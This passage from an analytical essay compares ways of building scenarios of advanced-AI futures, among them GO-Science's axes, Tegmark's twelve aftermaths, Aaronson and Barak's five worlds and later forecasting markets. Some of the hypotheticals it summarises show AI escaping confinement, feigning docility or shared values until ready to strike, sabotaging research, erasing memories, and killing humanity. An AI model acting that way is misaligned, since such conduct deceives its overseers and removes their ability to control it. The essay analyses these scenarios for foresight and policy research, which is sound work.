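The team formed the clusters by choosing broad situations it thought policymakers had to consider and asking whether changing a variable would alter the story enough to need a separate scenario. Its example is growing competition between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Twenty-four of the 210 combinations fit those conditions. Alignment is solved in only some of them, which could easily determine whether the outcome is a tense peace or the loss of human control. The example ends with a placeholder, "(parameters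 = …)", where CFG would have listed the values.

The final scenarios also depended on advice and news that arrived after the matrix was finished. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. After Chinese developers released competitive open models, CFG added a more decentralised ending to its scenario of rapid takeoff. Both changes were probably improvements, but neither came from combining variables.

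The result was five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. CFG presents them in a figure arranged by two "key variables", the pace of progress (fast or gradual) and the structure of development (centralised or decentralised). This gives only four quadrants, so at least two scenarios must share one. The figure is close to an ordinary 2×2, and neither axis covers alignment, which could decide whether humans keep control.

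### Expert votes in the UK scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), also combined morphological analysis with expert workshops. It began with 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each axis had two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, also a cut of 59%, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

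None of the five final scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation on the published scale from 1 to 5, although 16 of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. The description of the method doesn't explain whether the consistency check or the vote removed those 16. The scenarios vary more in safety. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" both score 5 for capability, but the first scores 4 for safety and the second scores 1.

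Part of the explanation may be that GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. It wanted to test policies, so it assumed no new action by the UK government, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. GO-Science clearly labels this exclusion, which is normative in Ritchey's sense. Because of it, the share of good outcomes in the set is not evidence of how likely AI is to turn out well.

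GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updated the work in June 2026. It separated labour displacement from use, making six axes, and scored each from 1 to 5. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but GO-Science reports no new shortlist drawn from them. It again wrote five scenarios, now grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In one new scenario, "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on safety standards, so the update covers cooperation better than the first set did.

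The update covers very advanced AI less well than the earlier set. Its only scenario relevant to planning for superintelligence is "Take-Off", a bad outcome in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the systems have hidden goals, and countries are racing. The update no longer has a scenario that combines very high capability with fairly good safety. It also drops the combination of very high capability and low use, which "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had represented with scores of 5 for capability and 2 for use. GO-Science acknowledges that this second combination could happen, but its new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption.

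### Rating 15 million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), the largest of these studies, uses 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, the kind of AI, the intensity of international competition and the quality of technical safety. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions instead of a yes or no. The paper reports 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but the factors multiplied to get that total add up to only 46 conditions. A forty-seventh would add several million combinations.

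Comparing conditions in pairs makes even this number manageable, because the printed factors require only 981 comparisons between conditions from different dimensions. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate each condition's likelihood and impact rather than make all those comparisons, then averaged the ratings of the two conditions in each pair. They removed logically inconsistent pairs in a separate step.

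Averaging the probabilities of two conditions doesn't measure how well they go together. Suppose experts give a fast takeoff a 40% chance and the continuation of current AI methods a 60% chance. The average is 50%, but the chance of both happening is at most 40%, and it is zero if a fast takeoff requires a new method. The average of two probabilities is never lower than the chance of both events happening, and it is usually higher. The survey is informative about single conditions. For example, respondents were more confident in a future with many interacting AI agents than in one with a single powerful agent. But whole worlds built by averaging these estimates deserve much less trust.

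### Different axes for different dangers

Another way to limit the number of combinations is to vary only the questions that matter for a particular danger. In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, defined six yes/no axes and chose three for each of four classes of crisis:

| Class of crisis | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse AI; tangible or intangible harm; whether AI has recursively improved itself |
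| Power concentration | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate use; autonomous or human-approved action |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; legitimate or illegitimate use; concentrated or diffuse AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended; concentrated or diffuse AI; autonomous or human-approved action |

Three two-way axes give eight cells in each of the four classes, or 32 in all, but the finished library has 28 scenarios. Crossing all six axes within each class would have given 4 × 64 = 256 cells. When several scenarios fitted the same cell, the researchers chose the most severe one. They wanted to know which government powers and skills would be useful in many different crises, so they valued variety over likelihood.

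Mengesha and colleagues sample this way because of a cautionary example from American disaster planning. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used to plan for emergencies concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism too. Spreading scenarios across fixed axes prevents this kind of accidental clustering, but the planners still influence the selection. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the bias is "declared rather than absent" and that another team would have drawn a different set. There are 20 ways to choose three axes from six. Under the choice they made, recursive self-improvement varies only in the loss-of-control class, though it could also matter if a small group used AI to seize power.

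### A thousand years of technology

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses possible versions of Earth in 1,000 years as examples of the kinds of technology astronomers might detect on distant planets. Analysts can't rely on current companies or rivalries for variables on that time scale, so the paper uses abstract ones. Three describe society: whether resources are scarce; whether one, few, all or none rule; and whether social life is hierarchical or distributed. These have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. Five variables about technology, such as how far it overlaps with the biosphere and whether it works without humans, have 360 combinations. Together, the eight variables give 5,760 possible worlds.

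The researchers scored each pair of values from 0 to 3 for consistency. A language model drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. They kept social pairs that scored at least 2 and technological pairs that scored 3. Three social combinations and 11 technological ones remained, which made 33 worlds. The researchers then judged which societies and technologies had compatible underlying myths and merged similar cases, which left ten worlds.

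In the three surviving societies, rule by one or a few goes with scarce resources and hierarchy, while rule by everyone goes with plentiful resources and a distributed society. No society with "rule by none" survived. None of the three combines abundance with a single ruler, which excludes the kindly AI ruler described by Aaronson and Barak and by Tegmark. Haqq-Misra and colleagues removed that combination based on a judgement about how politics and economics go together, not because it is logically contradictory, and a superintelligence could make that judgement wrong.

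### Recorded omissions and missing variables

Because these researchers published their variables and at least some of their exclusions, readers can find such gaps and argue about them. Someone who thinks an AI ruler could provide abundance can restore the rejected values and see which worlds return. Someone who rejects CFG's view of arms races can restore the excluded worlds and recount. With a list of stories, readers would have to guess whether the author had rejected a missing world or never thought of it. This is the method's main advantage over the other forms, but it depends on how complete the published record is. CFG's tables name 22 of its 25 original variables, and the clustering, where most of the narrowing happened, is much harder to reconstruct than the exclusions.

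Haqq-Misra and colleagues openly assume that humans have neither died out nor split into new species, and that no other animal on Earth makes technology. These assumptions rule out many possible aftermaths of superintelligence, but stating them lets readers see that the ten scenarios are not a complete list.

The method does not protect against omitting a variable, because its consistency check only compares values already on the list. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, a call for participants in the study by Kilian and colleagues, presented the method as a way to structure "all possible aspects" of a complex problem, and described 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. The finished study had 14 dimensions and 47 conditions.

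CFG's nine variables have gaps of this kind. CFG defines alignment as AI sharing its developer's goals, and no variable covers whether the developer serves the public, a government or only itself. The original candidate variables included whether Americans believe that AI is conscious, but the published tables have no entry for whether any AI has experiences. Adding that question would double the number of combinations from 512 to 1,024.

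## Tegmark's twelve aftermath scenarios

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) began with stories instead of variables. He describes twelve scenarios covering the next 10,000 years and asks readers which they would prefer. He writes that people can influence what follows superintelligence because they would build it themselves, whereas they would have no say in what a superior alien civilisation did when it arrived.

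The chapter opens with seven questions. Should superintelligence exist? Should humans survive as they are, merge with machines, or be replaced? Should humans or machines be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should a civilisation maximise good experiences, minimise suffering, or let this sort itself out? Should life spread into space? Does it matter whether future beings have a purpose we would find worthwhile? Tegmark asks readers to write down their answers, read the scenarios, and see whether they have changed their minds. A scenario planner would have turned two or three of the questions into the axes of a matrix.

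Some of the stories continue the book's opening tale, in which a company team called the Omegas secretly builds a superintelligence named Prometheus. Several also feature cyborgs (humans with technologically enhanced bodies) and uploads (human minds running as software).

### Living with superintelligence

In five scenarios, humans live alongside at least one superintelligence. In the libertarian utopia, many superintelligences compete with one another. They own most of the planet's computing power and have agreed on a single rule, which is to protect private property, including property owned by humans. In human-only zones, people have banned the sale of property to non-humans and live much as people do today, but with less poverty and disease. In mixed zones, most landowners have sold a little land to the AIs in return for a permanent income for themselves and their descendants.

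Tegmark doubts this would last. The superintelligences might merge, or the smartest might take over, and none of them needs humans. Even AIs that respected property rights could talk people into selling the rest of their land. He also objects that the only rule does nothing to prevent suffering, since a vindictive person could legally torture an enemy's uploaded copy in a virtual world.

In the benevolent dictator scenario, one superintelligence runs the world according to a subtle definition of human flourishing, and everybody knows it is in charge. It has ended poverty and disease and divided Earth into sectors for learning, art, partying, particular religions and so on. A few rules apply everywhere, such as bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add its own. Everyone wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or execute them.

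Most people there approve of the arrangement. Those who want more say in how society works keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Tegmark also expects many lives to feel pleasant but pointless, because people have no real reason to do science when the AI already knows the answers, or to invent things they could just ask for.

A protector god is about as powerful as the benevolent dictator and also wants people to be happy, but it hides so that they still feel in control of their lives. It works through small interventions that people mistake for luck. In the 1930s, for instance, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen and withhold any technology that humans could not understand and reinvent with a few subtle hints.

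The enslaved god gives people control instead of the feeling of it. Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology it invents. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default, but he sees many problems:

- The result depends on the controllers, and could be anything from a world without disease or poverty to a regime that uses other people as slaves and gladiators.
- Good controllers may have bad successors. Most organisations fall apart within decades, and he can name only one, the Catholic Church, that has lasted two thousand years.
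- The AI might escape. The more its controllers fear this, the less of its technology they can use, because they have to understand whatever they build.
- If several groups each had a captive superintelligence, the one that thought itself strongest might strike first.
- The AI might suffer. An unconscious AI would avoid that, but if it escaped and killed everyone, the result could be a universe in which nobody experiences anything.

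In the zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans alive, much as people keep pandas, and gives them food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that humans could also cause this by accident if they designed a friendly AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. The AI might confine them to a large "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of the planet for something else.

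### Replacement by AI

In the conquerors scenario, one or more AIs kill all humans, perhaps because they see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The civilisation that follows might be admirable or banal. In an example that Tegmark adapts from the roboticist Hans Moravec, humans receive a computer program by radio from space and run it. It becomes a superintelligence and covers the Solar System with factories and giant antennas. The last humans die convinced that it is doing something magnificent, but its only purpose is to send the same program on to other civilisations, like a computer virus.

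In the descendants scenario, AIs replace humans gently. Every person can have a robot child who learns from them and adopts their values, while a worldwide one-child policy phases humans out. The last generations feel proud and fortunate. Tegmark objects that over billions of years this may hardly differ from conquest, because the only certain differences are how the AIs treat the last few generations and what those people believe will happen next. The robot children could pretend to share human values until no humans are left.

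### Superintelligence prevented

The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. In this scenario, nobody has built a superintelligence. Robots make almost anything on request from free designs and recyclable materials, so people have abolished property. Everyone receives a basic income that covers any reasonable need but limits how much one person can claim. A network of brain implants lets people share experiences and can temporarily paralyse someone who seems about to commit a crime.

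Tegmark objects that the robots appear to be rather intelligent, yet people assume they feel nothing and have no rights. He also thinks the society is unstable. The novel never explains why superintelligence does not exist, and since technology is still advancing, someone would probably develop it before long.

A gatekeeper would solve that problem. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another, with as little interference as possible. It might begin by spreading the idea that superintelligence is undesirable. If researchers persisted, it could sabotage their work or erase their memories of it. Humans would otherwise run their own affairs, with help from robots slightly less intelligent than themselves. But the gatekeeper would not care if people caused great suffering or even went extinct. If settling other star systems required a superintelligence's help,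 it might also trap humanity in the Solar System forever.

In the 1984 scenario, a worldwide surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence. Tegmark believes that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology on a large scale, because otherwise any country that refused would eventually become rich and powerful enough to take over. In his version, people keep one another in check under rules that nobody can change, without a dictator, and the state has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record.

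Conn's one-line summary compares reversion to the way the Amish live, but the version in the book is much worse. After the Omegas take over the world, an engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots controlled by Prometheus demolish the cities and remove every trace of modern technology. A thermonuclear explosion then destroys the last robots and Prometheus, and the survivors farm with early medieval tools. Tegmark thinks this might prevent AI from being developed again for more than a thousand years, but such a society could do nothing about an approaching asteroid.

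In the self-destruction scenario, humanity kills itself before anyone builds a superintelligence. Tegmark's main example is nuclear war, which no reasonable leader wants but which could start by accident. He thinks the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Most scientists expect some people would survive a nuclear war, so he also considers weapons that could kill everyone. Two rival powers might each build swarms of tiny drones that spare only people wearing their own side's electronic tag. If war broke out, everyone would die, because nobody would be wearing both tags.

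### Sorting the twelve by their properties

Tegmark sorts the scenarios into three groups at the end of the chapter. Humans coexist with superintelligence in five, something prevents superintelligence in four, and humanity goes extinct in three. The groups overlap. He counts self-destruction as extinction, though it also prevents superintelligence, and he counts the gatekeeper scenario as prevention, though humans coexist with the gatekeeper, which is itself a superintelligence. Four of the twelve worlds (the egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion and self-destruction) contain no superintelligence, although reversion depends on one to bring it about.

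The book also has a table of the scenarios' properties. Six yes/no questions cover most of the differences between the scenarios: whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, whether they are safe, whether they are happy, and whether anything has conscious experiences.

Six questions give 2⁶ = 64 combinations of answers, but only 20 of these are possible. If there are no humans, they can't be in control, safe or happy, so only the questions about superintelligence and consciousness remain open, which gives 2² = 4 combinations. If there are humans, consciousness exists, and the other four questions give 2⁴ = 16.

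The table below places the twelve scenarios among those 20 combinations, based on Tegmark's descriptions. Humans count as in control if they, rather than an AI, decide how the world develops. They count as safe if something protects them from violence and catastrophe, and as happy if most of them seem content. A scenario appears more than once if its description fits more than one combination.

| Humans | Superintelligence exists | No superintelligence |
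|---|---|---|
| In control, safe, happy | Enslaved god with good controllers | Egalitarian utopia |
| In control, safe, unhappy | – | – |
| In control, unsafe, happy | Gatekeeper | 1984; reversion |
| In control, unsafe, unhappy | Gatekeeper; enslaved god with cruel controllers | 1984; reversion |
| Not in control, safe, happy | Benevolent dictator; protector god | – |
| Not in control, safe, unhappy | Zookeeper | – |
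| Not in control, unsafe, happy | Libertarian utopia | – |
| Not in control, unsafe, unhappy | – | – |
| Extinct, but something is conscious | Conquerors; descendants | Self-destruction |
| Extinct, and nothing is conscious | Conquerors; descendants | Self-destruction |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the libertarian utopia would belong one row lower if most people in it were miserable.

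The benevolent dictator and protector god scenarios share a cell because none of the six questions is about whether people know who rules them. The 1984 and reversion scenarios share two cells, although one is a modern police state and the other a world of medieval farmers. Conquerors and descendants also share two cells, which fits Tegmark's view that they may be nearly the same in the long run.

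Seven cells are empty. In four of them, humans have lost control even though no superintelligence exists, which could happen if less capable AIs gradually took over the economy and government. In two more, people are safe and in charge but unhappy. Tegmark describes boredom under an AI dictator, but people who governed themselves could be just as bored once machines did all the work. In the last, a superintelligence rules over people who are neither safe nor happy, which might be worse for them than extinction.

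The question of whether consciousness exists only affects how a scenario is classified when humans are extinct, because living humans are conscious. Whether the enslaved god suffers therefore does not change its place in the table, though Tegmark spends several pages on the question.

### The reader poll

The egalitarian utopia was the most popular scenario in the online survey that accompanied the book, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*. The 14,866 respondents chose to take a survey about a book on AI, so their preferences may be quite different from those of the general public.

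It is also unclear what respondents thought they were choosing. On his results page, Tegmark refers people to Conn's one-line summaries for a quick description and to the book for the pros and cons. The summary of the egalitarian utopia mentions peaceful coexistence, the abolition of property and a guaranteed income, but not the absence of superintelligence. People who relied on it may have voted for equality without meaning to reject superintelligence. Someone could also have picked reversion without learning that it starts with the deaths of nearly 99% of humanity.

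A later national survey of 2,000 American adults gives a better idea of public opinion, though on a different question. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. People who agree on that could still prefer different scenarios among the twelve.

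### Can a list without axes show what it lacks?

Tegmark says that his list is incomplete, but also that he chose it to span the spectrum of possibilities. He doesn't define that spectrum, so readers would find it hard to notice if somebody changed the list. In May 2026, Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* presented twelve scenarios, seven with Tegmark's names and five with new ones, as a finding of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he is a professor.

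Sorting the scenarios by their properties reveals only some of the gaps. *60+ Possible Futures*, a much longer list, includes worlds in which AGI turns out to be theoretically impossible, too expensive, or too difficult for humans to work out. None of the twelve scenarios covers these worlds, but they could easily fall into the same cells as the egalitarian utopia or 1984, so the table wouldn't show that they were missing.

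Sorting scenarios can also make a collection of them look like evidence about the future. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist, according to how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. It points out that most of the scenarios involve giving up control, but this could simply reflect which stories people found interesting enough to write.

The best defence of Tegmark's approach is that stories bring out values that a grid would miss. He reports that his friends and colleagues reached no consensus about the scenarios, and that people who liked one usually found something in it that bothered them. This evidence is anecdotal, and he doesn't compare stories with any other method. Stories might still work better because they include details that a label leaves out. Many readers who would accept a world where people are "not in control, safe, happy"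 would object to the benevolent dictator story, in which two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality must choose between prison and permanent exile from that sector.

Authors who use explicit categories may need this kind of detail too. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* specifies, for one favourable outcome, that centralised firms control the AI, society controls the AI's values, and the AI respects animals and potentially other AIs. The post also acknowledges that some worlds within a category would be better than others.

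The lack of axes matters less here than it would in a forecast, unless the list omits a world that many people would choose. Tegmark's list arguably omits one that many people would presumably like, in which a superintelligence serves everyone under an accountable government that could change course if something went wrong. The closest option is the enslaved god, but that also covers rule by a tyrant, and its name is unappealing.

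Tegmark could have split this scenario into two stories with the same AI but different governments. Comparing the votes would have shown how much people's support for human control depends on who is in charge. Some of his scenarios already allow similar comparisons. The gatekeeper could preserve the egalitarian utopia almost unchanged, so someone who likes the utopia but rejects the gatekeeper probably objects to a superintelligence guarding it, or to closing off superintelligence for good.

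## The five worlds of Aaronson and Barak

Aaronson and Barak published their five worlds in April 2023. They modeled them on Impagliazzo's scheme from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. One reader responded that Tegmark already had a list of possible AI futures. Aaronson and Barak's list is shorter, and its flowchart shows how the worlds are related.

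### Impagliazzo's worlds

Impagliazzo's five worlds are possible answers to the central open questions about hard problems and secret codes. The most famous of these questions is P versus NP, which asks whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Checking a completed sudoku is easy, for example, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every very large one. In rough terms, these are the five worlds:

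| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve |
| Heuristica | Some of these problems are hard, but hard cases almost never turn up |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, don't exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't use them to exchange secrets over an open line |
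| Cryptomania | Strangers can exchange secrets over an open line (public-key cryptography) |

Public-key cryptography requires one-way functions. One-way functions require problems that are hard in typical cases, and such problems can exist only if P and NP differ. These requirements rule out 11 of the 16 true-or-false combinations of the four statements, leaving one for each of the five worlds. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, had to judge which of its combinations were worth keeping.

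Researchers can still subdivide a world. When a commenter mentioned a newer one, Obfuscatopia, Aaronson replied that it was basically an extreme Cryptomania. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have long considered this analogue a "warmup" for the real problem. The proofs don't settle which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in.

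### The flowchart

Aaronson and Barak ask at most three questions: whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation recognisably continues, and whether the result is good.

- AI fizzles: AI-Fizzle
- AI doesn't fizzle, and civilisation recognisably continues:
  - with a good result: Futurama
  - with a bad result: AI-Dystopia
- AI doesn't fizzle, and civilisation does not recognisably continue:
  - with a good result: Singularia
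  - with a bad result: Paperclipalypse

In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still has a significant impact, but it disappoints people much as nuclear power did. This might happen because the cost of data and computation rises so steeply with performance that humans remain the better choice for most jobs. Aaronson and Barak also wonder whether politics could cause a fizzle.

Futurama and AI-Dystopia make similar technical assumptions. In both, AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and people use it as a tool. In Futurama, AI does many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost and can prove hard theorems. People get used to this, and AI helps to reduce poverty. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use AI for mass surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while many others lose their jobs. People also lose an old defence against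 oppression, because rulers no longer depend on humans who might refuse an order.

In the last two worlds, AIs improve themselves without needing human data, hardware or energy, and they pursue goals of their own. In Singularia they treat humans kindly, while in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction, either because they oppose human existence or because they are indifferent to it. The name Paperclipalypse refers to a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Aaronson and Barak add that such AIs might pretend to be docile tools until they were ready to strike, and people would then mistake their world for Futurama.

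### Regulation in each world

Aaronson and Barak think regulation is not very important in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its main purpose is to keep the world from turning into AI-Dystopia. They favour antitrust and open-science rules to stop a few companies or governments from gaining all the power. AI might have to go through trials before mass deployment, as drugs do. Regulators would also try to keep the most advanced AI from dangerous people, but would put more effort into defending against misuse. Aaronson and Barak compare this to how most democracies regulate cryptography.

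In Singularia, regulation would presumably be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed up AI. In Paperclipalypse, almost nothing short of a worldwide ban backed by military force would help, and ordinary rules might gain a few years at most. Aaronson and Barak suggest that this could be a reason to focus on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is. A commenter called Bruno objected that a few more years would be a gigantic win, as they would be for a terminally ill patient.

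Rules that suit one world could also be disastrous in another. Another commenter, Jisk, argued that antitrust and open science would produce a close race between many developers, leaving each little time for safety checks. That might be acceptable in Futurama, but it would be catastrophic if superintelligence were coming. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite rules on openness, and called this a central reason to regulate slowly and cautiously. The flowchart is useful here because two officials who disagree about openness may find that they really disagree about how powerful AI will become.

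The advice for Singularia and Paperclipalypse is much less useful, because it assumes people already know how things will turn out. Suppose half of the worlds on this branch would end well, and a safety rule would raise the share to 60%. The rule would look unnecessary in Singularia and futile in Paperclipalypse, yet it would have saved humanity in one world out of ten. Aaronson and Barak expect regulation to influence whether the result is good on the milder branch, and they could have considered whether it would do so here too.

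### How far the analogy holds

Impagliazzo's worlds don't change, but Aaronson and Barak accept that humanity could move from one AI world to another. A commenter called jonathan preferred to treat low, medium and high capability as phases, with good and bad versions of the last two. On that view, AI-Fizzle and Futurama would both be temporary unless people deliberately stopped at one of them.

Aaronson and Barak also concede that some people might call the same future Futurama and others AI-Dystopia. People already disagree similarly about modern technology, which has lifted billions out of poverty but left great inequality. Replying to a comment, Aaronson called AI-Dystopia the most "politically loaded" of the five. He suspected that people who describe such a future usually believe the wrong people already hold too much power, and expect AI to give those people more.

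The amount of change is also hard to judge. When a reader asked how to classify the world of 2023, Aaronson replied that the categories depend on how a future differs from the present, so the present was by definition closest to AI-Fizzle, though someone struck by the speed of progress might choose Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Barak suggested using changes in GDP to distinguish AI-Fizzle from the two middle worlds, and the middle worlds from the two extreme ones. GDP would help measure the amount of change, but it couldn't separate Futurama from AI-Dystopia, since an economy can grow quickly while a small elite takes the gains.

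In another reply, Aaronson suggested that the worlds are points on a continuum, so a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. The second equivalence is hard to accept because extinction is permanent, whereas people living under an oppressive government may one day get rid of it.

### Worlds that fit badly

The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which we all become cyborgs would fit. Aaronson named it "Cyborgia" and said it probably belonged within Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. He thus classified it by how good it is, without addressing whether civilisation recognisably continues. Cyborgs also fit neither branch very well, because AI is a tool on one and a separate species on the other.

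Another reader, Malcolm S, missed a world that changes enormously but is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Aaronson pointed to the passage about people disagreeing over Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Malcolm replied that those worlds involve only moderate change, and placed all five on a chart with the amount of change from 0 to 2 and its value from −2 to +2:

| Amount of change | Very bad (−2) | Bad (−1) | Neutral (0) | Good (+1) | Very good (+2) |
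|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | | | AI-Fizzle | | |
| Moderate (1) | | AI-Dystopia | | Futurama | |
| Large (2) | Paperclipalypse | | *(empty)* | | Singularia |

Malcolm thought the world marked as empty might be far more likely than either of its neighbours, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. The chart shows that Aaronson and Barak assume larger changes will also be more clearly good or bad, an assumption they don't argue for.

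A commenter called fred described one world that might fill the gap, in which AIs serve people so well that most people have no reason to learn anything difficult, and humanity gradually becomes like pampered dogs. He added that dogs have, in a sense, aligned a much smarter species with their own interests. Aaronson said this insight won the thread.

Christopher, another commenter, proposed "Suffocalypse", in which AIs care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to give them good lives. They might keep people in tiny cages and pump them full of happy drugs. The flowchart puts this world under Paperclipalypse because it is bad and civilisation doesn't recognisably continue, but humans haven't gone extinct. Grosof's future of joyful AIs without humans has the opposite problem, since it matches the description of Paperclipalypse but Grosof would call it good.

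### Yudkowsky's objection and the causes of doom

Aaronson and Barak wrote that in the usual depictions of Paperclipalypse, AIs have a strong but strangely specific goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, replied that an AI could cause doom without such a goal. It might have thousands of desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy, but the result would be the same if satisfying the rest meant using up all the nearby galaxies and none of its desires included people living happily ever after.

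Barak answered that the post had called the single goal a "canonical" depiction, not the only one, and that having a thousand strong goals is much the same as having one. He also doubted that advanced AIs would want to use everything up. He argued that people have learned to conserve species partly because they can't predict what they will need, and that an AI planning to survive for a very long time would face uncertainty too. A commenter called Paul replied that such an AI could preserve humans in small zoos or DNA banks without leaving them free.

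This argument could easily affect how likely people think Paperclipalypse is, though it doesn't affect which worlds count as Paperclipalypse. A reader who believes that extinction requires an AI obsessed with paperclips will probably consider it less likely than one who believes that most sets of goals would lead to extinction.

Daniel Paleka objected to the whole method. He argued that Aaronson and Barak sort worlds by outcome and then describe one typical world for each. The categories look well separated because the typical worlds they chose are far apart. But two worlds that differ only in one person's decision might have completely different outcomes. Paleka concluded that the classification provides no information that anyone could act on.

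Another exchange under the post supports his point about causes. Ilya Zakharevich described a clever but short-sighted AI that makes a stupid mistake and destroys humanity and itself. Aaronson considered this a variant of Paperclipalypse, but Zakharevich objected that preventing such a mistake is very different from controlling an AI that kills people in pursuit of its goals, and a safety researcher would presumably agree.

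Still, Paleka's conclusion is too strong. How far AI will go involves more than whether the outcome is good, and the argument over openness shows that the answer matters for policy. His criticism applies mainly to the flowchart's last question, where the categories distinguish success from failure but leave out the decisions that led to either.

### Forecasts of the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, but forecasters soon did. Dan S, who worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus, first proposed that Aaronson, Barak and a third person vote at an agreed date on which world had come about, and that the public forecast their vote. Aaronson declined, and Barak said that Metaculus might not survive if civilisation didn't continue in a recognisable form.

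The platform opened a question anyway, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which it plans to settle in January 2050. Two markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, run until 2150. One is tailcalled's *Which AI future will we get?* and the other is Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*. The table gives their percentages on approximate dates:

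| Forecast | Date | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2025 | 12 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 20 | 16.5 |
| tailcalled's market | September 2024 | 5 | 18 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| tailcalled's market | January 2025 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 33 | 16 |
| tailcalled's market | Early 2025 | 0.7 | 38 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
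| tailcalled's market | May 2025 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Manifold's other market | April 2025 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Manifold's other market | December 2025 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |

By August 2025, 245 forecasters on Metaculus had given Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. The other two worlds made up the remaining 25.5%. These figures were the same in October.

The swings in tailcalled's market are too large to treat as changes in informed opinion. AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% while the number of traders rose only from 51 to 55. The two Manifold markets also disagreed in spring 2025, when one gave Paperclipalypse 30% and the other 7%. Traders would normally profit from such a gap until it closed, but here they would have to wait more than a century for the payout. Metaculus's numbers are steadier, though not necessarily more accurate, because it combines many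 people's forecasts and a single person can't move the result nearly as much.

It is also unclear how anyone would settle these questions. tailcalled calls one market "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when resolving it. Site moderators will decide the other according to their opinions in 2150. One trader asked whether a world war that stopped AI development would count as AI-Fizzle, and another asked what would happen if there were several gods and only some were benevolent. Nobody can collect a payout after human extinction, so the price of Paperclipalypse may be too low.

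The flowchart helps show where the two platforms' forecasters disagree. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave 51.8% to the two worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues and 36.5% to the two in which it doesn't. Their forecasts implied a 52% chance of a good result on the first branch (27.1 / 51.8) and 55% on the second (20 / 36.5). In December, the corresponding chances on Manifold were 80% and 84%. Neither group expected more radical change to be worse. They disagreed more about whether people would be happy with the result than about how far AI would go.

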